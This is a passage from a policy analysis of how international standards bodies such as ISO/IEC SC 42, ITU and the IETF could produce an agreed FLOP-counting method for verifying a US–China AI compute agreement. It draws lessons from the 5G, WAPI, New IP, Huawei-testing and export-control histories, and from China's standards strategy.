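- At least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour.
- No more than one-quarter of all votes are against.

Abstentions don't count. Neither do negative votes that come without technical comments.

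Suppose 30 participating members vote on a method for counting FLOP, with 20 for and 10 against, which just meets the two-thirds requirement. Six other national bodies also vote, all in favour. The draft still fails, because 10 of the 36 votes (27.8 percent) are negative and the limit is one-quarter.

The draft would pass with four more favourable votes from outside the committee, because 10 negative votes out of 40 is exactly the one-quarter allowed. Countries that have never sent an engineer to the committee, and may not have a large data centre, can therefore decide whether the method becomes an international standard. The draft would also pass if two of the ten opponents forgot to attach technical comments, because the count would then be 8 negative votes out of 34, or 23.5 percent.

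Real ballots can be about this close. In 2010, ISO members voted 60 to 18 for a draft standard on social responsibility, so 23.1 percent of the votes were negative. If two members had switched from yes to no, the draft would have failed, according to 26k-estimation (2010), a website that analysed the vote. The final version passed later that year, with the United States voting against it.

China has also lost a vote of this kind. In 2007, JTC 1's members rejected a draft based on Office Open XML, Microsoft's document format. After a meeting to deal with the comments, national bodies had 30 days to change their votes. The draft then passed, although China voted against it. Quality Digest reported that 75 percent of participating members were in favour and 14 percent of all votes were against.

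### Why winning the vote is not enough

Neither defeat mattered much, because nobody needed China's cooperation to save a document in Microsoft's format. Verifying an AI agreement, however, requires the cooperation of the country being inspected. Suppose China loses a vote on how to estimate utilization, and a verifier then uses the winning method to put a Chinese training run at 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP, just over the limit. China can reply that it objected to the method from the start. It can also refuse to admit the equipment the method requires, and the votes of dozens of other countries would not get the verifier into the data centre.

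The United States could also be outvoted, as could the United States and China together. If all 49 participating members of SC 42 voted and nobody else did, a draft could pass by 37 to 12 with both countries among the 12. Thirteen votes against would defeat it, so 13 other countries could block a method that both the United States and China wanted.

Consensus protects the two countries less than the word suggests. Before a ballot, the committee's chair must judge whether the members broadly agree. If an important group keeps objecting, the committee's leaders must try in good faith to resolve the objection, but they don't have to succeed. Under ISO/IEC rules, sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto", though the objectors can appeal.

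The US and Chinese governments would have to accept the method in the agreement itself, however their national standards bodies voted. China's member is a government agency, but ANSI, the US member, is a private organization, and American companies have a large say in its positions. It could vote for a method that the White House later rejects.

### Three years, with some shortcuts

New rules that took effect on 5 October 2026 give each project 36 months to reach final approval (ISO, 2026). A project for a full international standard can get one extension of up to 12 months. ISO and IEC automatically cancel projects that miss the deadline. This should prevent a repeat of the twelve years that the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention spent on mixtures, though a cancelled project would leave the method unfinished.

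Voting and commenting take up much of the time. National bodies normally have 12 weeks to vote on a proposal, at least 8 to comment on a committee draft, 12 to vote on the main draft and 6 to vote on the final one. These periods add up to 38 weeks, not counting the time engineers need to write and revise the text. A committee can shorten the first vote to 8 weeks and sometimes skip the committee draft. If the main draft passes without needing technical changes, it can go straight to publication.

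The 36-month limit excludes time spent on interlaboratory testing, in which several laboratories try the same method and compare results. American and Chinese laboratories could therefore spend a year comparing their FLOP estimates without that year counting toward the limit.

A new project needs approval from two-thirds of the participating members that vote. In a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of the members in favour must also commit to providing experts, so if the United States and China did, they would need three more countries to do the same. A committee can ask for an exception if only a few members have the necessary knowledge, which is arguably true of very large training runs.

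ISO/IEC also offer two quicker kinds of document. A *Technical Specification* covers a subject that is still developing, and needs approval from two-thirds of the participating members that vote. A *Publicly Available Specification* meets an urgent need, and requires only a simple majority of those members in an eight-week ballot. Within six years, the committee must convert it into another kind of document or withdraw it.

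A committee can use the second kind to adopt a document that an outside organization has already published. American and Chinese laboratories could write a counting method together, test it on real machines, and bring it to SC 42 once it worked. This seems better than asking 49 delegations to invent one. But the rules permit competing specifications on the same subject. An American group and a Chinese group could each persuade a majority to publish its own method, and the verifier would then have two official ways to count the same run.

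### What the other bodies offer

ITU-T protects governments more strongly than any other existing body. It has a light procedure for ordinary technical texts, but a single government at the meeting can block approval of a text with policy implications. A method for verifying a treaty would surely have such implications, so the United States, China and each of the other 192 member states would have a veto.

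American companies might not take part if ITU hosts the work. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) reports criticism that ITU's weak procedures let in poor or politically motivated proposals, and that some major American companies have dropped out as a result. The paper objects that IEEE is not truly international, because a disproportionate share of its participants are based in the United States, and Chinese officials might well agree. US export controls have also made some American engineers unsure what they may discuss in committees with certain Chinese companies.

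The IETF avoids formal votes. Its working group chairs judge whether there is rough consensus, sometimes by asking participants to hum for or against a proposal. The result depends more on whether anyone has an unanswered technical objection than on how many people attend, which makes the process attractive for settling questions about measurement. But a government that lost such an argument would have no vote to point to, and might find it hard to explain the loss to its parliament or party leadership. The IETF would be better suited to a narrow job, such as defining the format in which a chip sends its signed report.

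Consortia have the engineers who know the hardware, but their members are largely companies that make or buy the chips, so some of the people writing the inspection method would work for the companies being inspected. This needn't rule consortia out, because national bodies could vote on a consortium's method before it became an international standard. The specification for the security chip found in most business laptops went through this process. The Trusted Computing Group wrote it, and JTC 1 published it as ISO/IEC 11889 after national bodies had voted on it.

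OIML may have the most relevant experience, because it writes recommendations for instruments such as fuel pumps. A pump's owner has a reason to make it overstate the amount of petrol, so regulators need seals, software checks and test procedures designed on the assumption that somebody may try to cheat. OIML's member states also accept a moral obligation to implement its recommendations as far as possible, which is more than ISO asks of its members.

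However, OIML has so far left most AI standards to others. Its AI subgroup's page, *International Standards on AI*, mainly lists ISO and IEC documents. In October 2026 the subgroup was encouraging governments to comment, through their national standards bodies, on an ISO/IEC draft on designing AI certification schemes. OIML would be more useful for checking the power meters in a data centre than for deciding which computation counts under an agreement.

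### Patents and secrets

Patents could give a company more influence over the method than its government has. ISO, IEC and ITU share a policy under which a committee may include a patented technique if the holder states that it will negotiate licences worldwide on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Without that statement, the committee normally can't include the technique. If licences prove unavailable after publication, the document goes back to the committee.

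The best way to copy traffic between chips might depend on a patent held by a chip maker that dislikes inspections. The company could delay the method by saying nothing. A standards committee can only ask the company to cooperate, but the governments that sign an agreement could require their own companies to grant licences.

Secrecy is a harder problem. A verifier might need to keep secret the questions it uses to test whether a model can help make a weapon, or the rule it uses to choose which parts of a training run to repeat. Under the ISO and IEC rules, the main draft goes to all national bodies, and ISO alone has 170 members. A cheating developer would probably get the draft before the vote. A consortium could keep a draft among its members, but those members might include the developer.

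A treaty secretariat can protect confidential information better than a standards body can. It can vet its staff, limit who sees a document and punish leaks, and the parties can agree in advance on what it may collect. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, has an annex on confidentiality. Developers are also more likely to show a model's weights or code to a small group with legal duties than to a committee of hundreds of experts.

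This suggests splitting a test of dangerous capabilities into two documents. A public standard could specify the access testers need, the scoring method and the report format. The secretariat would keep the questions in a second, confidential document. Counting FLOP needs less secrecy, because knowing how a verifier multiplies chips by time doesn't make it much easier to hide the chips.

### Existing bodies or a new one

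*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) made the early case for using existing organizations. Cihon argued that ISO, IEC and similar bodies already know how to reach agreement among experts and spread the result, which other institutions can then enforce. These standards bodies had spread cybersecurity practices to nearly 160 countries. They also give rivals a place to reconcile opposing views, and an initial agreement on definitions or measurements can lead to stronger commitments later, as it did in nuclear test bans and environmental treaties.

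Cihon also acknowledged that market pressure does much less to make companies adopt standards for fundamental research, which customers never see, than standards for things they sell. The same is true of large training runs inside a laboratory. An international agreement could supply the missing pressure, so this objection is weaker for a method that a treaty cites than for a purely voluntary one. Cihon also complained that the leading AI laboratories with concerns about safety were absent from the committees. A method for counting computation would be hard to write without the people who run the computers.

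*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* proposes that government AI institutes supply that expertise. Some of these institutes already cooperate in an international network. The paper compares three groups of countries.

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration (the United States, nine other countries and the EU) | High | Low | High |
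| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High |
| The broad membership of SC 42 | Low | High | Low |

The proposal recommends the group that includes China for trust-building standards, such as incident response plans, and assigns measurement and testing to the Seoul signatories, who have similar values. This division makes sense for deciding how much risk is acceptable, but it should be reversed for verification, because rivals need a shared way of counting FLOP much more than allies do.

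A more recent objection is that the traditional standards bodies are too slow. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, one of whom complained that some people who write standards see every problem as a job for ISO. Roberts and Ziosi concluded that the traditional bodies should handle well-established, "trailing-edge" problems and form partnerships with newer institutions for "leading-edge" technical details. Their case study was bias in language models, where people disagree about what fairness means, so the conclusion may be too pessimistic about standards for counting arithmetic operations, but it fits tests of dangerous capabilities fairly well. Delays to the European standards for the EU's AI Act also suggest that the traditional bodies are too slow.

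ISO, IEC and ITU have promised to work together. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) describes the Seoul Statement, which the three organizations issued on 2 December 2025. The statement commits them to consider the social side of technology, pay more attention to human rights, strengthen an inclusive community of standards-makers, and help build AI skills through public-private cooperation. None of these commitments concerns checking whether states keep an agreement. The statement makes the organizations a little less likely to develop competing verification methods, but it is no evidence that any of them has prepared to host such methods.

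The argument for a dedicated body is that it would give the parties to the agreement more control. Its members would be the states that had accepted the limits, and they could require both the United States and China to approve every method. Its staff could replace a leaked test in days, without a ballot. But if a new kind of chip made the old counting method understate one country's training runs, that country could veto the new method. The negotiators would need a rule for this, perhaps an automatic expiry date that forces both sides to renegotiate.

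A dedicated body would also need money, laboratories and experts whom AI companies want to hire. Domestic regulators and buyers of computing would have less reason to adopt its methods than to adopt an ISO standard, so fewer people would use the methods and find mistakes in them.

A small American and Chinese group should probably draft the public counting method, then publish it through SC 42 and have each government accept it separately. The secret tests belong with a treaty secretariat, if one is ever created, but the drafting group wouldn't have to wait for that. With support from three other countries, the two national bodies could propose a project to SC 42 now, and the first vote would take 12 weeks.

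## Rivals on the same committee: lessons from telecommunications

An SC 42 project on counting FLOP would put American and Chinese engineers in the same working group, possibly including some from Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company under US trade restrictions since 2019. Telecommunications engineers are used to working with rivals. Huawei and its American and European competitors write mobile phone standards together, and a phone bought in Chicago will usually work in Chengdu. But Chinese and Western engineers have also argued for years over Wi-Fi security and the internet's basic protocol, and Huawei has passed shared security tests without persuading governments to allow its equipment in their networks.

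### Dividing up 5G

Radio signals pick up errors on their way to a phone. A *channel code* adds extra bits to a message so that the receiver can find and correct the errors. In 2016, 3GPP, the industry partnership that writes mobile standards, had to choose new codes for 5G. Companies cared a lot about the choice because some held patents on a candidate code or had spent years designing chips for it. By August they had formed three camps.

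| Preferred code for fast data | Some of its supporters |
|---|---|
| LDPC, which dates from the 1960s | Qualcomm, Samsung, Nokia, Intel, ZTE, Xiaomi, Oppo |
| Polar, which dates from 2009 | Huawei, China Mobile, Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone |
| Turbo, the 4G code, with LDPC for the highest speeds | Ericsson, LG, Orange, NEC |

Each camp included companies from more than one country. Several Chinese phone makers sided with Qualcomm, and several European operators sided with Huawei, so it was hard to treat any result as a national defeat. A committee on AI verification might not have this advantage, since each government will be thinking about its own data centres.

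Companies choosing a channel code for 5G could agree on the facts and still disagree about how much risk to take. The chairman planned for the group to choose the code at a meeting in Lisbon that October and to agree on the observations behind the choice, which seems a good way to keep the evidence separate from the bargaining (AccelerComm and others, *Observations on channel codes for NR eMBB data*, 2016). Two days before the meeting, Huawei (2016) announced that polar codes had reached 27 gigabits per second in a field trial and could serve all three main uses of 5G. In Lisbon, Ericsson, Orange and six other companies cited the agreed observations against polar codes. The group had accepted that engineers could build polar decoders, but also that nobody had yet done so commercially. *WF on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (AccelerComm and others, 2016) concluded there was "significant risk",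 and also raised concerns about LDPC.

In Lisbon, the group chose LDPC for large blocks of data, and it finished the deal in Reno in November. LDPC would protect the data, and polar codes would protect the control channels, which carry the short messages that a network and a phone use to organize their transmissions. An attendee commenting on the blog 3G4G (2016) called the deal "an exciting way forward", while Signals Research Group's *The Politics of 5G Standardization* (2016), by analysts who were also there, called it "an agreement of sorts".

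The split had a decent technical reason, because polar codes do well on short messages. It also gave each of the two main camps a place in every 5G phone, while the turbo camp lost. But eighteen months later, Chinese internet users accused Lenovo, a Chinese computer company, of betraying its country by supporting LDPC in Lisbon. Lenovo's founder had to defend the company in public, and Huawei issued a statement thanking Lenovo for its support of polar codes. An engineer who remembers this may hesitate to agree with the other side about utilization, even when the other side is right.

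A method for counting computation would be harder to divide up. Unlike the two codes in a phone, two counting methods would do the same job, and if one gives 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP and the other 0.91 × 10^26, the verifier can't tell whether the limit was exceeded. Averaging them gives 0.975 × 10^26, just under the limit, and encourages each side to propose a method that errs in its own favour. A better compromise would give the methods different jobs. One side could draft the procedure for estimating the total from chip records, and the other the procedure for re-running samples of the work. The verifier would use both, and investigate if the results differed by more than an agreed margin.

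### WAPI and the secret cipher

In 2003, the Chinese government announced that all Wi-Fi equipment sold in China would have to use WAPI, a Chinese security system. Tech Monitor reported that WAPI was incompatible with 802.11i, the IEEE's security standard for Wi-Fi, and that it relied on a secret encryption feature. According to Ellinger (2006), a foreign manufacturer had to work with one of 11 Chinese companies to get access to that feature, which could mean showing its designs to a competitor. Intel and others called the requirement a trade barrier, the US government objected, and China postponed it.

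China also tried to make WAPI an international standard through ISO and IEC. Chinese delegates walked out of one meeting in a dispute over who could withdraw a proposal from the fast-track procedure, and they accused ISO of favouring 802.11i. The two systems went to parallel ballots, which closed in March 2006. Members could support both, and InformationWeek reported that 22 percent voted for WAPI and 86 percent for 802.11i. CERNET, China's education and research network, reported 8 votes for WAPI and 24 for 802.11i, along with Chinese complaints that the other side had violated ISO's ethics and rules.

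China had published the cipher, called SMS4, by the time the result came out, but only in Chinese. After finding almost nothing about it, Strombergson (2006) asked a cryptography mailing list, in *ISO rejects WAPI (for now)*, whether anyone had analysed it. The cipher in 802.11i, by contrast, had won a public competition in which cryptographers spent several years trying to break the entries. People come to trust a new cipher after many attacks on it have failed, which takes time after publication. ISO and IEC eventually added SMS4, under the name SM4, to their international standard on encryption algorithms in 2021.

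The defeat probably had other causes besides secrecy. 802.11i was already well established, and InformationWeek found the result unsurprising. The attempt to make WAPI compulsory must also have made it harder for foreign engineers to judge the proposal on its merits, since a vote for it would have strengthened the case for keeping their employers' products out of China.

China didn't accept the result. Mail & Guardian's *China complains after encryption system rejected* (2006) reports that WAPI's promoters accused their opponents of "dirty tricks" and that China would keep using the system at home. In 2009 the China National Body, which represents China in ISO, was again arguing for WAPI and refusing to adopt 802.11i as a national standard because of alleged security loopholes. The first iPhones officially sold in China that year had no Wi-Fi, and Apple later added it together with WAPI.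 Stanley (2022) was still answering Chinese objections to the Wi-Fi standard in *8802-2020 FDIS Ballot comments and responses*, sixteen years after the vote.

If the United States proposed that AI chips report their FLOP using an algorithm that only American companies may inspect, China would have the same reason to refuse that Intel had in 2003. A committee that won't publish the whole method at least needs to let both countries' engineers examine it long enough to find the mistakes, which could easily take longer than writing the method.

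### New IP and the wrong committee

The IETF maintains the Internet Protocol (IP), which sets out how computers address data and pass it to each other. According to the Internet Society (2020), a non-profit that supports the IETF, Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and China's industry ministry asked an ITU advisory group in September 2019 to start work on a replacement called "New IP". Huawei argued that future uses, such as holographic calls, would need more than the existing protocol could offer.

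An ITU focus group had been studying these future uses since 2018. Badran (2022), in *Internet Evolution Approaches*, called the group's analysis of gaps in existing technology very high-level and noted that the group had not formally engaged with other standards bodies. It held no formal meetings at the IETF, whose protocol Huawei wanted to replace.

The IETF answered in March 2020 with its *Response to "LS on New IP, Shaping Future Network"* (2020). According to the copy that CERNET (2020) published with a Chinese translation, the IETF saw no evidence that existing protocols couldn't evolve to meet the challenges in the proposal. It warned that a top-down replacement would probably create isolated networks that couldn't communicate properly with the rest. It also asked the ITU to turn away proposals to change IETF technology until the IETF had discussed them, and promised to do the same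 for ITU technology.

The IETF is not neutral about whether another body should replace its best-known protocol. The opposition of telecommunications operators is better evidence, since they buy Huawei's equipment and would have had to install the new system. ETNO, the association of European operators, opposed the proposal. *Do We Need a New IP?*, by Hogewoning, reports that RIPE NCC, which hands out internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, used its own ITU membership to object as well. Many Western commentators also feared that the new design would make it easier for governments to control what people do online.

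According to the Internet Society, Huawei brought a modified version to two ITU study groups in July 2020 under the name "Future Vertical Communications Networks". The new name did not persuade the operators. The ITU never launched the large project the sponsors had requested, though NANOG's *Proposals at ITU-T for Internet Evolution Raise Serious Concerns; According to ISOC* describes how related proposals kept appearing in ITU study groups.

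New IP stalled mainly because its sponsors offered a solution before they had persuaded the people who run networks that there was a problem. The Internet Society suggested the opposite order. The focus group would finish its work, compare its findings with what other organizations were already doing, and take any remaining needs to the appropriate body. A counting method for AI has an easier start because there is no established international standard to displace. But once SC 42 publishes a standard, a government that dislikes it could propose a rival at the ITU, where that government has its own vote.

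### Passing the test and losing the market

Mobile operators and equipment makers share a security test for network equipment, the Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS). 3GPP writes the test specifications, and the GSMA, the operators' trade association, runs the scheme. Auditors examine how a company develops and maintains its products. A laboratory accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, which the OPCW also uses, then tests a particular product against 3GPP's specifications. The manufacturer chooses the laboratory and pays for the test.

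Huawei announced in 2020 that its 5G base stations and core network equipment had passed the Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS). In the same year, the British government decided that operators must remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, and Sweden banned it from new 5G networks. Britain had already been examining Huawei's equipment for ten years, far more closely than NESAS does, so its decision was not due to a lack of testing.

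The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury in 2010. Huawei owned and funded it, but the staff needed the same kind of British security clearance as intelligence officers, and they could read Huawei's source code. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chaired an oversight board, with a senior Huawei executive as deputy. Ernst & Young checked every year that Huawei's headquarters wasn't interfering. This arrangement was about as good as a supplier and a customer that distrusts it are likely to get.

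The closer examination made the British less confident. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) concluded that the centre had provided assurance that any risks to national security "have been sufficiently mitigated". By 2018 the Oversight Board could give "only limited assurance". The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) recorded further serious defects in how Huawei wrote software and "no material progress" on the old ones. The board had also judged Huawei's plans for fixing them inadequate. Its members, who included Huawei's own representatives, agreed on this report unanimously. Li and Soo reported in the South China Morning Post that the board had ruled out Chinese state interference as the cause of the defects, which came from bad engineering.

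One of the centre's problems would come up again with AI. Its staff read source code, but a phone network runs a compiled version of it, and if the two don't match, the staff haven't inspected the product in use. The board called this match "binary equivalence", and in 2020, ten years after the centre opened, Huawei provided it for eight product builds. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), Huawei promised it for all officially released versions of the products it sold to British operators from December 2020. A laboratory testing an AI model would similarly need to show that the model it tested is the one the developer uses. This should be easier if the developer gives the verifier access to both copies, because the verifier can compute a short digital fingerprint of each copy's weights and compare the two.

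The centre also depended on Huawei to supply hardware. In 2020, Huawei delivered six of the nine pieces the centre had requested late, and a contractual problem limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products to examine. The board found that the late deliveries did no harm, but it insisted that the NCSC be able to choose freely. The verifier of an AI agreement should likewise be free to choose which training runs to inspect, because a developer who can influence that choice could keep a violation from being inspected without faking any results.

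### Why the tests didn't settle it

An American decision, rather than a laboratory finding, led to the British ban. In May 2020, the United States tightened its restrictions on chips made for Huawei with American technology. Huawei would have to redesign its products around other chips, and the NCSC feared that it could no longer give sufficient assurance about some of the redesigned products. The British government announced the ban in July. The HCSEC Oversight Board had no input into the government's decisions on Huawei that year, according to its 2020 report.

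The American restrictions on Huawei also made it harder for Britain to find faults in the company's equipment. The inspection centre was part of a company on the US list of restricted firms. The listing reduced the centre's productivity, and Huawei and the NCSC had to move it into a new company to keep it running.

A laboratory can show that one version of a product meets a list of requirements. Governments were asking whether Huawei might add something harmful in a later update, whether the Chinese government could force it to, and whether the company could get parts. A perfect score on the NESAS tests would not have answered these questions. The GSMA designed the scheme as a common baseline and left decisions about suppliers to operators and governments.

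A verifier checking whether a training run stayed below 10^26 FLOP has a narrower question, which a good measurement could answer. But the parties should decide beforehand what a country gains by passing. China might expect a record of compliance to help it buy American chips. If the United States then refuses to sell them for some other reason, China may see little point in cooperating with the next inspection.

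The parties would also have to accept whoever does the testing. In October 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission moved to bar Chinese laboratories from testing electronics for the American market, according to The Star's *US bans Chinese labs from testing electronics ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The measure targets laboratories with alleged ties to the Chinese military and gives American laboratories until December 2028 to expand their capacity. Chinese and American laboratories still grade each other's work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, so safeguards such as blind samples may matter more than good relations between the two countries.

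### What American engineers may tell their Chinese colleagues

Under US law, an engineer who describes unpublished technology to a foreigner may be exporting it, even if both are in the same room. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which meant that American companies needed a licence to export to it anything the export rules covered. It was unclear whether they also needed one to discuss technology with Huawei in standards committees, and the department has tried to answer that question four times. The table is based on the history given by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), the part of the department that administers export controls.

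| Date | What the department permitted | What remained unclear or forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Work on 5G standards with Huawei, under a temporary licence | Other standards |
| June 2020 | Release of low-level technology to Huawei in recognized standards organizations | Work with other listed companies |
| September 2022 | Release of low-level technology and software, and some encryption, to most listed companies | Work with over 400 companies listed since June 2020 under other provisions |
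| July 2024 | The same kinds of release, whichever listed companies are present | More sensitive technology, and standards that nobody intends to publish |

In response, American companies stopped sharing information in some international committees, and standards bodies began to see the United States as a poor place to hold meetings. One organization expected its lawyers to keep it out of any meeting that a listed company might attend. Such attendance was hard to predict because committees often don't record participants' employers. Someone who had worked on the exemptions said in WTTL's *Standards Export Control Rule Published* that companies sometimes "don't even know who will be at the table". Much of this evidence comes from industry comments, and industry wanted looser rules. But the bureau accepted the complaint and concluded that losing American influence over standards was a bigger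 security risk than releasing low-level technology.

The current rule, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Patents and standards-related activity*, has two conditions. The technology or software must belong to certain categories, chiefly items that the United States controls lightly or does not control individually, plus some encryption and spacecraft items. The work must also concern a published standard or one the participants intend to publish. According to the bureau, the text was the same in August 2026.

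Several details are convenient for an AI agreement. The 2024 change removed a phrase that had limited the exemption to voluntary standards, so American engineers can probably still use it if a treaty makes the method compulsory. The exemption also includes conformity assessment, such as testing whether a laboratory follows the method correctly. And since 2022 the work no longer has to take place in a recognized standards organization, so a small group of American and Chinese engineers could plausibly rely on the exemption while they draft a method to bring to SC 42. (They should ask a lawyer first.)

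The rule's limits would matter too. An American engineer could explain how to estimate utilization from ordinary records, but would probably need a licence to give a Chinese colleague unpublished design details of an advanced AI chip. The group might need those details to decide whether a chip's reports are reliable. It is less clear whether participants could share secret test questions without a licence. The rule requires a published standard, or one that the participants intend to publish, but it doesn't require them to publish everything they share while applying it. Questions for checking models against a public testing standard might therefore qualify if the technology in them belongs to the permitted categories, but questions unconnected to a published standard would not.

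The rules around the exemption also keep changing. In September 2025 the bureau extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, and then suspended the change. The suspension now lasts until 10 January 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). If the suspension ends, an American engineer with something sensitive to share will need to check both a Chinese colleague's employer and its owners. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued in November, added restrictions on foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. A working group on AI verification should get written advice on its planned exchanges before the first meeting.

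### Signs of a failing committee

Committees rarely announce that they have stopped working, but the disputes over 5G, WAPI and New IP suggest some warning signs that a negotiator could watch for. Most of these signs can also have innocent causes.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Rival drafts for measuring the same thing | The drafts suit different kinds of chip | Try both on a training job of known size |
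| A crowd of new members before a vote | The subject has become commercially important | See whether they contribute technical work, and whether the result depends on them |
| A delegation withholds part of its method | It has a real trade secret | See whether a rival laboratory can reproduce the result without that part |
| A proposal moves to another body | The first body lacked the right experts, or ignored a fair objection | See whether the new version answers the objections to the old one |
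| Engineers stop speaking in meetings | Their lawyers are unsure about export rules | Get a licence or written advice, and see whether they start again |

Attendance is especially hard to interpret. 3GPP had record attendance in 2016 and more proposals on channel codes than it could discuss, but it still produced a standard that works. The 2007 vote on Microsoft's document format was a clearer case of packing. More than twenty companies, many of them Microsoft's business partners, joined the Swedish committee shortly before it voted and swung the vote in favour. The Swedish standards institute annulled the result only because one company had voted twice, since the rules allowed companies to join at the last minute and vote for a business partner.

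A committee can also fail without any of these signs. The easiest way to get rivals to agree is to write something vague, such as a requirement that developers estimate utilization "using an appropriate method". Both countries could vote for that, and the committee could publish it on time. An American and a Chinese laboratory might then both follow the standard and still put the same training run on opposite sides of the limit.

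## China's standards strategy and what it means for a shared method

A committee that wanted a precise method for counting FLOP would need help from the Chinese delegation. China's position on the method would pass through several government agencies, at least one state institute and the companies that own the chips, although foreign commentators often describe the country's standards strategy as if a single office ran it.

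### Who speaks for China

| Institution | What it does | Where foreign engineers would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Standardization Administration of China (SAC), part of the market regulator | Publishes national standards | ISO and IEC, where it holds China's vote |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Runs industrial and telecommunications policy | ITU, where it leads the Chinese delegation |
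| TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards | Drafts standards on information security and AI safety, under the guidance of the internet regulator | SC 27, whose work it follows for China |
| China Electronics Standardization Institute, under MIIT | Provides the secretariats for TC260 and for the Chinese committee on AI standards | SC 42 and SC 27 |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), also under MIIT | Researches telecommunications and AI, and tests products | ITU |
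| Companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and China Mobile | Supply most of the engineers | All of these, and the IETF |

Most Chinese national standards are voluntary, as elsewhere, but the government can quickly make one compulsory. TC260 drafted a standard on how to label text and images made by AI, and companies have had to follow it since September 2025. If the government accepted a method for counting computation, it could require Chinese developers to use that method in much the same way.

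Negotiators might well give the counting method to SC 42 and signed chip reports to SC 27, which would bring in two Chinese committees. The committees share a secretariat but answer to different parts of the government. The industry ministry wants Chinese chips to sell, while the internet regulator worries more about security, so they may not agree on what a chip should reveal to a foreign inspector. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, made a similar point about dialogue between the Chinese and US governments in China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), suggesting that the two sides identify which departments are responsible and warning that several might have to coordinate.

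### The plans and their targets

"China Standards 2035", the best-known name in China's standards strategy, was a research project that SAC and the Chinese Academy of Engineering ran from 2018 to early 2020. The government never published a plan under that name. In October 2021 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, instead issued the *National Standardization Development Outline*. MIIT and three other agencies followed it in July 2024 with guidelines on standards for the AI industry.

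| Document | Deadline | Main numerical targets |
|---|---|---|
| *National Standardization Development Outline* (2021) | 2025 | Develop a national standard in less than 18 months on average |
| | | Convert more than 85 percent of international standards into Chinese ones |
| | | Get standards out of at least half of certain state research projects |
| AI industry guidelines (2024) | 2026 | Write more than 50 new national and industry standards |
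| | | Have more than 1,000 companies promote and apply them |
| | | Take part in writing more than 20 international standards |

The 85 percent target deserves more attention abroad, because a government that promises to adopt most existing international standards is probably not planning to replace them with its own. The target also favours a counting method, since Chinese policy would favour turning a published SC 42 standard into a national one. Adoption isn't guaranteed, though. China's long refusal to adopt the IEEE's Wi-Fi security standard shows that officials can make an exception when they care enough.

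China's target of taking part in 20 international AI standards is modest. SC 42 alone had 101 documents published or in progress in September 2025, so China could meet the target by working on about a fifth of them and on nothing in any other committee. Taking part is also easy, since an engineer who sends in comments has arguably done it.

The guidelines do cover AI chips, computing equipment and computing centres, so Chinese engineers could arrive at SC 42 with a finished national standard on, for example, how to measure a data centre's performance. The committee could work from that text, which would give the Chinese draft a head start if no American one had been written yet.

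### Activity and control

Most figures on Chinese influence measure how active China is. Nikkei, for example, counted 830 documents on wired communications that China submitted to the ITU in 2019, more than South Korea, the United States and Japan combined. In the early 2020s China ran roughly a tenth of ISO's committee and subcommittee secretariats. That number had grown rapidly over a decade but was still lower than Germany's or the United States'.

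The number of submissions is a poor guide to how many succeed or how much they matter. Two large contributions to a counting method, for example, would matter more than fifty small ones. Some Chinese local governments also pay companies that lead the writing of an international standard, which gives those companies a reason to submit proposals that nobody else asked for.

Figures with a denominator give a less dramatic picture.

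| Measure | China's share |
|---|---:|
| Convenors of SC 42's five working groups, 2024 | 1 of 5 |
| Votes for WAPI in the 2006 ballot | 8 of 32 |
| Elected top officials of ITU, from the November 2026 elections | 0 of 5 |
| Seats on the ITU Council, same elections | 1 of 48 |
| Seats on ITU's Radio Regulations Board, same elections | 1 of 12 |

The ITU figures come from *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* (Alexander, 2026), by a former US official who worked on internet policy. Candidates from the United States, Bahrain, Japan, France and Estonia won the five top posts, with the Japanese official in charge of standards.

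Holding the top post at a standards body gives a country little control over what the body adopts, because a secretary-general can publicize a proposal but can't vote it through. In 2020, Chinese officials headed both ITU (Houlin Zhao) and IEC (Shu Yinbiao), yet China's New IP proposal still stalled at ITU that year.

Lower-level posts may matter more than top ones for a technical method. A working group's convenor sets the agenda and decides when to end a discussion, and the project editor writes the draft that everyone else must argue to change. If the draft sets utilization at 40 percent unless a developer proves otherwise, anyone who objects has to make the case for a different number. Negotiators should probably worry more about who edits the section on missing records than about the nationality of ITU's leader.

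### Two focus groups in Geneva

In July 2026, at its AI for Good summit in Geneva, ITU launched focus groups on embodied AI, which controls robots and other machines, and on the identity of AI agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the embodied AI group has Chinese leadership and will meet next in Hangzhou. The coalition behind the work on agent identity is more mixed, with Huawei and China Mobile alongside the French company Thales and the governments of France and South Korea. CAICT is leading a separate effort to build a testing system around an existing ITU standard for benchmarking AI models.

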